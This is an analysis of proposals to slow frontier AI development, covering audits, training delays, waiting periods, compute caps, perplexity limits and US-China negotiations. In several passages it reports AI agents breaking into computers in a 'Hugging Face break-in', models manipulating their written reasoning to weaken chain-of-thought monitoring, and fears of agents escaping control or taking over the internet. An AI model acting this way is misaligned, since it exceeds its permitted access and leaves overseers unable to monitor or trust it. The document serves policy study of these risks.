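**Safety laws cost money and delay releases.** Opponents fear that both burdens would fall hardest on small companies, but the current bills mostly avoid this by exempting them. A company that spent just enough on AI to need the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would have spent about $333 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a fairly deep audit costs at least $1 million, and $1 million is about 0.3 percent of that spending. Delay is a more serious problem because models have a short commercial life. A law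 delays competitors too, but patients and businesses that would have benefited from the new model also have to wait.

**Large companies may use the law to keep out competitors.** This is a good reason to be suspicious when they help write it. The FRONTIER Act has the Commerce Department set the standards, which is safer than leaving it to three market leaders, though they will certainly lobby the department. The act's spending and revenue thresholds protect start-ups but create a loophole. A company could spend $10 billion on a powerful model and avoid the audits if it and its affiliates sold almost nothing. Lawmakers could close this loophole by making high spending alone enough to trigger the audits.

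**The rules may soon be out of date.** Better training methods could produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a related complaint about SB 53, under which a state agency recommends changes each year but the legislature has to pass them.

A law can let regulators update its other parts. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year, and could withdraw a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards. Nat Purser, who works at Brundage's institute, told Hashim that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

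## What would be slowed, and how much time it would buy

Brundage's four steps would prepare AI companies for a slowdown but would not slow anything, so companies or lawmakers would still have to decide what to slow. They could delay large training runs, the use of new models for AI research, or the public release of finished models. The choice greatly affects how much time a slowdown would buy. In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, and a group of forecasters estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days.

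*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability comes into existence in a given jurisdiction. By that definition, when a company has a model matters much more than when customers get it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) adds that a real slowdown must either reduce an input to AI development, such as compute for training, compute for experiments, or the labour of people and AI agents, or make companies use these inputs less efficiently.

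### Why delaying release is not enough

A company first *pretrains* a model on an enormous amount of text. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. Staff can start using the model as soon as it works well enough, including to help build the next one. Public release comes last, so delaying it doesn't slow the earlier stages.

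OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Five days later it revealed that its researchers already had a more powerful, unreleased model, which had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

They also rely heavily on such models. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI can use a model for this work before releasing it.

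A release delay still has some effect on progress. The company loses sales that could have paid for more chips, and competitors can't train their models on the new model's outputs, but chips that would have served new customers become available for research. The main benefit is protection against misuse, since criminals can't use a model that nobody outside the company can reach.

If a company decided never to release a finished model because it behaved badly in tests, progress inside the company could still continue. The company could apply what it learned from training that model to the next one.

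### Pachocki's case for slowing down

On 6 September, three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown in development itself. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) observes that AI has become more intelligent mainly because companies have trained it with more compute. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that this pace of progress could continue until AI largely drives its own development. He thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones.

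He thinks companies do not understand these systems well enough for that, because an AI system is grown through training more than it is designed by engineers. He worries most about how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had learned some limits but not the general principle. They kept to a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but they broke into computers, which also went against the values OpenAI had tried to teach them.

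OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning directly, so that training gives the model no incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He therefore expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress.

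Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument against his own position is that defending against other AI requires continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Attackers will have capable agents, and some agents may pursue objectives of their own. Defenders will need powerful, well-behaved AI to secure infrastructure and respond in real time. He accepts this argument but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

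He wants both to direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring and to coordinate a slowdown in development when those fall behind. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the whole industry is subject to the same safety requirements, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Brundage's proposals would supply much of what such enforcement needs.

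Pachocki writes in the essay that he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, yet OpenAI is working to automate that research because he believes a company can't otherwise stay at the frontier. This is the competitive pressure that Brundage's article was about. Pachocki also has a technical reason for continuing, which is that safety advances have often depended on advances in AI itself. For instance, researchers could not monitor chains of thought until they had built models that reason in words.

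### Anthropic's two delays

Amodei's rough target for a slowdown, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He wrote that this could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent, so researchers had little to study. Current models show many of these problems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

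Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters against theft. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

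Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the new model for safety work and continue its other research with older models.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. As an optimistic case, Häggström assumed that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability.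 A 14-day wait for each generation would add a total of 84 days.

### How six weeks could become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has a computer model of how AI research could speed up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate the effect of Anthropic's training delay. In the median result, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland and his colleagues think this is slightly too low.

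The estimate is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows how this works. Suppose the delayed AI model would make research faster by a fraction *g*, and that researchers have to do without it for *T* days. They lose the extra work it would have done in that time, but once they have it, they catch up at the higher speed. The final delay is

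*D* = *T* × *g* / (1 + *g*).

If *T* is 42 days and a new model speeds up research by 6 percent, the delay is about 2.4 days. A 25 percent speed-up gives a delay of 8.4 days, and a doubling of speed gives 21 days. The formula therefore matches the project's result if the speed-up is roughly 5 to 8 percent. A speed-up of that size is plausible for one new model compared with a slightly older one, but nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figure.

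The formula also assumes that a better pretrained model is useful but not essential. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into AI that matches the best human researchers. But if Pachocki is right that AI becomes more intelligent mainly through larger training runs, a dangerous capability might not appear until Anthropic finishes the run it has delayed, and most or all of the six weeks would count.

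The slowdown also depends on what Anthropic does with the chips in the meantime. It will recover some of the lost progress if it uses them to run more capabilities experiments, but not if it uses them for safety research or to serve customers. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That reduces an input in Larsen and Dean's sense, so it could slow Anthropic more than the training delay does.

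A delay at one company may also have no effect on when the first dangerous AI appears. If OpenAI or Google would have built it first, a six-week delay at Anthropic would not change the date unless that company waited too.

The AI Futures Project gives a sound reason for its low figure. Readers may suspect it of making Anthropic's effort look small because it wants a much longer slowdown, but it also published estimates that credit the 14-day wait with a larger effect. The figure leaves out the value of the work done during the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, it may stop a less careful developer from gaining several months. Amodei gave security and alignment as the main purposes of the delay, and both could improve a good deal in six weeks even if dangerous AI arrives hardly any later.

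### Longer waits and limits on research compute

A waiting period slows progress more than a single training delay because it applies to every new model. In his second essay, Amodei suggested that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. Lifland estimated how much different waits would delay two milestones: AI that can do all AI research as well as the best people, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

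| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| **60 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| **90 days** | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not estimated |

The first two columns of results come from Lifland, who gave a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock. The two sets of figures are consistent, but this is not independent confirmation because both come from the same model.

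The total delay can exceed a single wait because each delayed model is also late to help build its successor. It does not grow much further because researchers can keep using the last model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. None of these results comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. A company might instead argue that a new version is not significantly better and so needs no wait.

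annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to check compliance. The company would send an auditor a hash of a model's parameters, like those used to identify models in a data centre, and could then use that version only for safety tests until the period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, partly because a rule that stopped it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named version early to deal with a specific incident. The AI Futures Project had floated a far stricter version in August, under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

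Larsen and Dean would limit compute instead. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to making AI more capable and 19 percent to serving customers. They estimate that capping capability work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI that improves AI.

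That is a rough estimate, and Larsen and Dean are not confident about the details of their plan. They define capabilities research broadly on purpose, because a company could otherwise label an experiment that serves both safety and capability as safety research. But the plan has the important advantages of reducing an input directly and letting the company earn money by using the freed chips to serve customers. The plan would also depend on Brundage's first and third proposals, because competitors have no reason to believe a company's own account of how it uses its chips.

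### Limits on what models can do

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to discuss a limit on the models themselves. In November Pachocki published a graph of OpenAI's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

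Researchers often express the loss *L* as *perplexity*, which is *e*^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone guessing among 10 equally likely options. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but warns that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. It could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a very able model that never writes the letter Z. Because it would give Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this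 trick but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, as a first standard that companies could improve. Its main attraction is that it ties the length of a delay to progress on safety. A fixed wait ends after 14 or 60 days even if no one has learned anything, but under Pachocki's plan a company that had not reached the milestone would have to keep waiting. Pachocki did not specify who would decide when a company had reached it.

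### A slowdown or a full pause

Lifland and his colleagues would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project recommends, but does not forecast, such a slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A pause is easier to define than a slowdown and probably easier to enforce. An inspector can see whether a company has stopped training, but would need many measurements to tell whether it is training at half speed. A pause also avoids arguments about which improvements count as small. Opponents of a pause often ask how anyone would know when to end it, and a slowdown has the same difficulty because a company that continues slowly needs some evidence that the next step is safe.

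The case for a gradual slowdown is that researchers can study each new model before building a better one. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and Pachocki's examples suggest that the same may be true of new safety methods. Society would also continue to get some of the benefits of better models. But if companies understand each generation less well than the last, as Pachocki fears in the case of monitoring, moving slowly will only postpone the danger.

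Pachocki's limits offer a compromise, because in practice they could work as a series of short pauses. Companies would stop at a limit, learn to monitor the models they had, and then continue to the next limit.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to take this position, because no other position could justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting a good example.

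The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. If researchers need one or two years, a well-designed slowdown could be enough. Lifland thinks they need many years. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Curi and colleagues. His statement makes one or two years look optimistic, though it doesn't prove that the work will take many.

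### Howard's suggestion

In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) suggested what he called an easy solution. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that the rule would also prevent one company from gaining too much power. Howard accused Anthropic of using its best model for such research while trying to stop others from doing the same.

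His argument works only until a competitor catches up. Suppose company A has the best model. Company B uses it to build a better one and takes the lead, so B must stop using its new model for research. But A may now use B's model to build something better still. At each step, someone is using the best model in the world to build a better one. If competitors are only a few months apart, the rule might hardly slow them.

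The rule would work better for sharing power than for slowing progress, and sharing power is closer to what Howard wants. He does not think anyone should try to slow AI that improves itself, and would rather open it up as widely as possible. He argued that a company that calls for a slowdown while it has the best model should be the first to accept limits. That is a fair test of sincerity, and Anthropic meets it during each 14-day wait. But the rest of the rule would give every other company, including those with poor safeguards, access to the most capable model available.

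### What a delay would cost

The most serious harm from a slowdown would be to people whom more advanced AI could have helped. Old and gravely ill people have the least time to wait. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 paper on racing teams, responds to the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI. He points out that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

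About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a figure invented for illustration, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. With a world population of about 8 billion, lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, so on his view a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only a thousandth of that risk. If AI could instead prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by almost 0.4 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could still think a well-used year would achieve that.

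A slowdown has only downsides if the time is wasted. Even a useful delay could lead to a later jump, which researchers call an *overhang*. If a company stops training but keeps buying chips, its first training run after the pause can be much larger than its last one before it. In Larsen and Dean's example, lifting the cap would let the company raise its research compute from 15 to 64 percent of its total, more than fourfold. Better algorithms can also accumulate unused, and a competitor that stole them could move ahead at once.

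Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, meaning that progress speeds up once the limits are lifted. They argue that this makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress does more damage than the extra time prevents. Lifting limits gradually would reduce the speed-up, and so would limiting research on better algorithms. Limits on that research would be harder to enforce, though, because small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs.

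How much defensive work would be lost depends on what companies slow. A ban on training better models would deprive defenders of those models. Anthropic's waiting period restricts only research on capabilities, so the company could use a new model to find and repair security flaws from the first day. Delaying release may be worse for defence than delaying research, because hospitals and power companies cannot use a model that stays inside an AI company. Giving trusted defenders limited access would avoid some of that loss.

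Pachocki's argument for haste is also weaker if everyone slows down, because defenders then face less capable attackers. Defenders need time as well as intelligence, since an AI system may find a flaw in minutes, but the people who run the affected computers can take months to install the repair. Developers who refuse to slow down, or whom an agreement can't reach, are the best reason to keep improving defensive AI.

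Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible could support pacing too. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", after a saying that careful work saves time. OpenAI, for example, lost research time over the summer when it paused training and tightened controls after the Hugging Face break-in. A worse accident could lead governments to stop the whole industry for a year. If Anthropic's six-week delay sets it back by only three days of progress, the delay would save more time than it loses, on average, by lowering the chance of such a stoppage by one percentage point.

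## Whether a slowdown would hold between countries

*Pacing the Frontier* says that countries, like companies, are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the United States, that worry is mostly about China. The usual objection is that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would continue and catch up, which would be worse than a race the United States is winning. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown in mid-September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). He also called them part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026).

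Dario Amodei, who supports a slowdown, told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what would happen if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

### Whether China would continue

Amodei's essay of 12 September made it harder to tell how China would respond to an offer to slow down together. He called for a slower pace and said that achieving this worldwide would require China's cooperation, but he also asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He believed that his measures against China, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

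Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development together, but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry went further, calling the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

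The description of the proposal as a Cold War tactic comes from a commentary in the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, though TechRadar and others attributed it to the Chinese government. Xinhua's report of Guo's reply contains no such phrase. The commentary appears in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The Chinese words mean "Cold War script", and Reuters translated them as "Cold War playbook".

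The commentary accepts that rapid AI progress has created a danger of losing control that all of humanity shares. It objects to the order of Amodei's plan, in which the United States would first cut off China's supplies to widen the gap and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. It argues that excluding one of the world's largest and most open suppliers of AI would make the technology harder to control. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking both cooperation and containment.

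Slowing AI development and extending the lead over China are compatible in principle, because a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down and more to bargain with. But Chinese officials have little reason to treat a proposal as a safety measure when it comes from someone who also wants China to fall further behind.

Xi Jinping and the head of China's Ministry of State Security have both expressed concern about AI, but neither has offered to limit Chinese development. The ministry's head has called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In November Xi urged the United States and China to address such risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety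 Coordination* (2026).

Some Chinese developers feel the same pressure as their American competitors. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to do this as well as he does within six months to a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he explained that he keeps working because other companies' models would end his career even if he sabotaged his own company's training. Pachocki gives much the same reason for OpenAI's work on automated research. Liu also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. His post suggests that Chinese developers would be suspicious of a slowdown led by those two companies, though it is one researcher's view and not government policy.

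If the United States slowed down alone while tightening its restrictions on China, Chinese companies would almost certainly continue. Nobody knows how China would respond to an offer of equal, verified limits, because the US government has not publicly made one.

### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. He used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag in cybersecurity was longer, at six to seven months.

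A gap of three months usually means that a closed model first reached the open model's current score about three months earlier. The two estimates can both be right because Raschka's covers a broad range of abilities, while Epoch AI's covers only hacking and related skills. They were also made seven weeks apart, and a single new release can change such a figure by months. The gap may also be larger in cybersecurity because American companies train their models to refuse many hacking requests, which leaves other developers fewer answers to copy.

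Neither figure measures the whole gap between the two countries, for several reasons:

- **Unreleased American models.** Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If those were three months ahead of the public models, Raschka's gap would double to six months.
- **Unreleased Chinese models.** Chinese companies may also have better models than they have published, which would make the gap smaller.
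- **Computing power.** A benchmark does not show how many copies of a model a country can run. This matters a great deal for automated AI research, in which thousands of copies may work at once.
- **Training for the test.** A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without making it equally better at other work.

### How much time a lead can buy

Whether China would catch up depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Suppose that both countries normally advance at the same speed and the United States is *G* months ahead. It then slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed, while China continues at a fraction *c*. China draws level after

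*G* / (*c* − *s*)

months. Since the United States loses 1 − *s* months of progress in each of them, by then it has postponed its own progress by

(1 − *s*) × *G* / (*c* − *s*)

months. If China continues at full speed, *c* is 1 and this equals *G*, however sharply the United States slows down. A country with a three-month lead can therefore buy three months of delay before its competitor draws level. It could do so by stopping for three months or by working at half speed for six. If China slows down as well, the same lead buys more time. The table assumes that the United States works at half speed.

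| US lead at the start | China at full speed | China at three quarters of its normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | Level after 6 months, with 3 months gained | Level after 12 months, with 6 months gained |
| **6 months** | Level after 12 months, with 6 months gained | Level after 24 months, with 12 months gained |
| **12 months** | Level after 24 months, with 12 months gained | Level after 48 months, with 24 months gained |

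If China slowed to half speed too, it would never catch up.

These calculations leave out any acceleration from automated AI research, which could let a country that didn't slow down catch up much sooner. They also assume that the United States is willing to use up its whole lead. Even so, they show that the objection is much stronger against a long slowdown than a short one. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay set back dangerous AI by two or three days, which would have used up almost none of the American lead. A 60-day wait for every new model would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months, which is most of a three-month lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would require a much longer lead or slower progress in China.

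### Whether Chinese progress depends on American models

An American slowdown could also slow Chinese companies, because some of them use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Distillation saves a developer much of the work of discovering how to solve difficult tasks. The developer still needs a good pretrained model and plenty of compute, and the resulting model is not normally better than the original.

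If Chinese companies made all their progress this way, they would slow down as much as American ones, and *c* would fall to *s*. If they made none of it this way, *c* would stay at 1.

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web. The six include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

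Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several in the progress of Chinese models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique, and developers elsewhere do use it. Both sides have an interest in their version, since American companies want protection from cheaper competitors and Chinese companies want credit for their own research. The public evidence shows that distillation probably helps, but not how far Chinese models would fall behind without it.

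Companies behind the leader also learn from its published research and from the leaks and thefts that AI Frontiers describes. If American companies made fewer discoveries, Chinese companies would have less to learn in these ways. Chinese companies would also have less to copy as they narrowed the gap, so overtaking the United States would probably be harder than catching up with it.

However, a slowdown would not have this effect immediately, because Chinese companies could continue to learn from models already on sale. They would get less help if American companies also delayed public releases.

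### What chip export controls add

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei wants it to keep these controls, crack down on smuggling and stop Chinese companies from using powerful chips in data centres abroad. With less compute, Chinese companies can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and put fewer AI agents to work on research. In the calculation above, export controls lengthen the American lead and lower China's speed, so they could make a slowdown last longer even without Chinese consent.

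Amodei hopes his measures will widen the lead over three to five years, but he also fears that badly behaved AI agents could cause a disaster within a year. Export controls may have had little effect by then. China could also make more of its own chips, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so.

The controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. The United States tightened them just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved after the meeting. Analysts told CNA that the new restrictions could strain the improving relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

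The US government could instead offer to relax the controls in return for limits on what Chinese companies do with the chips. It would need a reliable way to check that the companies stayed within those limits, since it could not easily get the chips back if China broke the agreement.

A commentary in AI Frontiers suggests that either country could slow the other without an agreement, by cutting off chip suppliers or sabotaging training runs with cyberattacks. It also warns that such retaliation could grow into a wider conflict.

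### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than a race

Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Many Americans who disagree with him about slowing down share this concern. To decide whether the danger of a Chinese lead justifies a race, they would also have to weigh it against the danger of losing control of AI.

The enmity measure *e* from Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams is useful for this comparison. At its maximum of 1, a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of an AI disaster by *x* and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by *y*. It is worthwhile if

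*x* > *e* × *y*.

For example, if a slowdown lowered the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points and raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 points, it would be worthwhile for anyone whose *e* was below 0.2. People who think a Chinese lead would be half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5) would prefer to race. Much of the disagreement is therefore about values and about how the Chinese government would use advanced AI, and benchmarks can't settle either question.

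A slowdown short enough to leave the United States ahead would hardly raise the chance of a Chinese lead, so even someone with a high *e* could support it.

The objection also depends on the assumption that racing would keep the United States in front, which is uncertain. By Chris Meserole's figures, the American lead had already shrunk by about two thirds while American companies were racing. AI Frontiers argues that racing harder might not protect the lead, because the leader's secrets would continue to leak. Protecting model parameters from theft would help the United States whether or not it slowed down.

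### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI incidents, but have not publicly discussed a common pace for AI development. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

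Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week, agreeing to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The governments used different terms for AI when describing the dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. The difference is small, but negotiators would need precise shared definitions before they could limit anything.

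The alert channel has a similar problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. By 17 November, the governments still had not published a threshold or said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American test model broke into a Chinese company's servers in an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, Chinese officials might well suspect the US government.

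A working channel could prevent that mistake without slowing AI development. It would also give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information, which a more ambitious agreement would require. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details.

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. He warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but he sounded more open to them in early November.

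BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The report is unconfirmed and does not make clear what the guardrails would require. At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Trump and Xi may return to the subject soon, because officials expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

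Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His proposal is closer to China's public position than to Trump's, since Xi has also called for a global framework. But Guterres can't make any country accept limits. Earlier that month, neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, a smaller and weaker declaration on AI safety.

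### What each side would gain from an agreement

Some of the dangers would affect both countries wherever the AI came from. AI Frontiers mentions mass unemployment, terrorists with better weapons and AI agents that escape control. Each government also has reason to fear that the other will gain a decisive military advantage. In other respects, the two countries would want different things from a slowdown:

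| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible gains** | More time for safety research without losing its lead, and evidence of what Chinese companies are doing | Protection against a sudden American breakthrough, a say in the rules, and possibly access to better chips |
| **Possible losses** | Some of its lead, and company secrets that Chinese inspectors might learn | The chance to overtake the United States, and the secrecy of its own projects |

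Which country gained more would depend on the design of the limits. If both countries agreed to advance at half speed, the American lead would last about twice as long, and Chinese leaders might see the agreement as a way to keep their country in second place. If the countries instead agreed on a maximum level of capability, American companies would have to stop first, and Chinese companies could continue until they reached the same level. The United States would then lose its lead but keep its greater computing power. A limit on pretraining loss like the one Pachocki proposed for companies would have the same effect if it applied to both countries.

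Inspections would also be unequal. Chinese inspectors at OpenAI would probably learn more that was useful to their own companies than American inspectors would at DeepSeek. The US government might accept this if it believed China could steal most of those secrets anyway, but American companies would object to giving them away.

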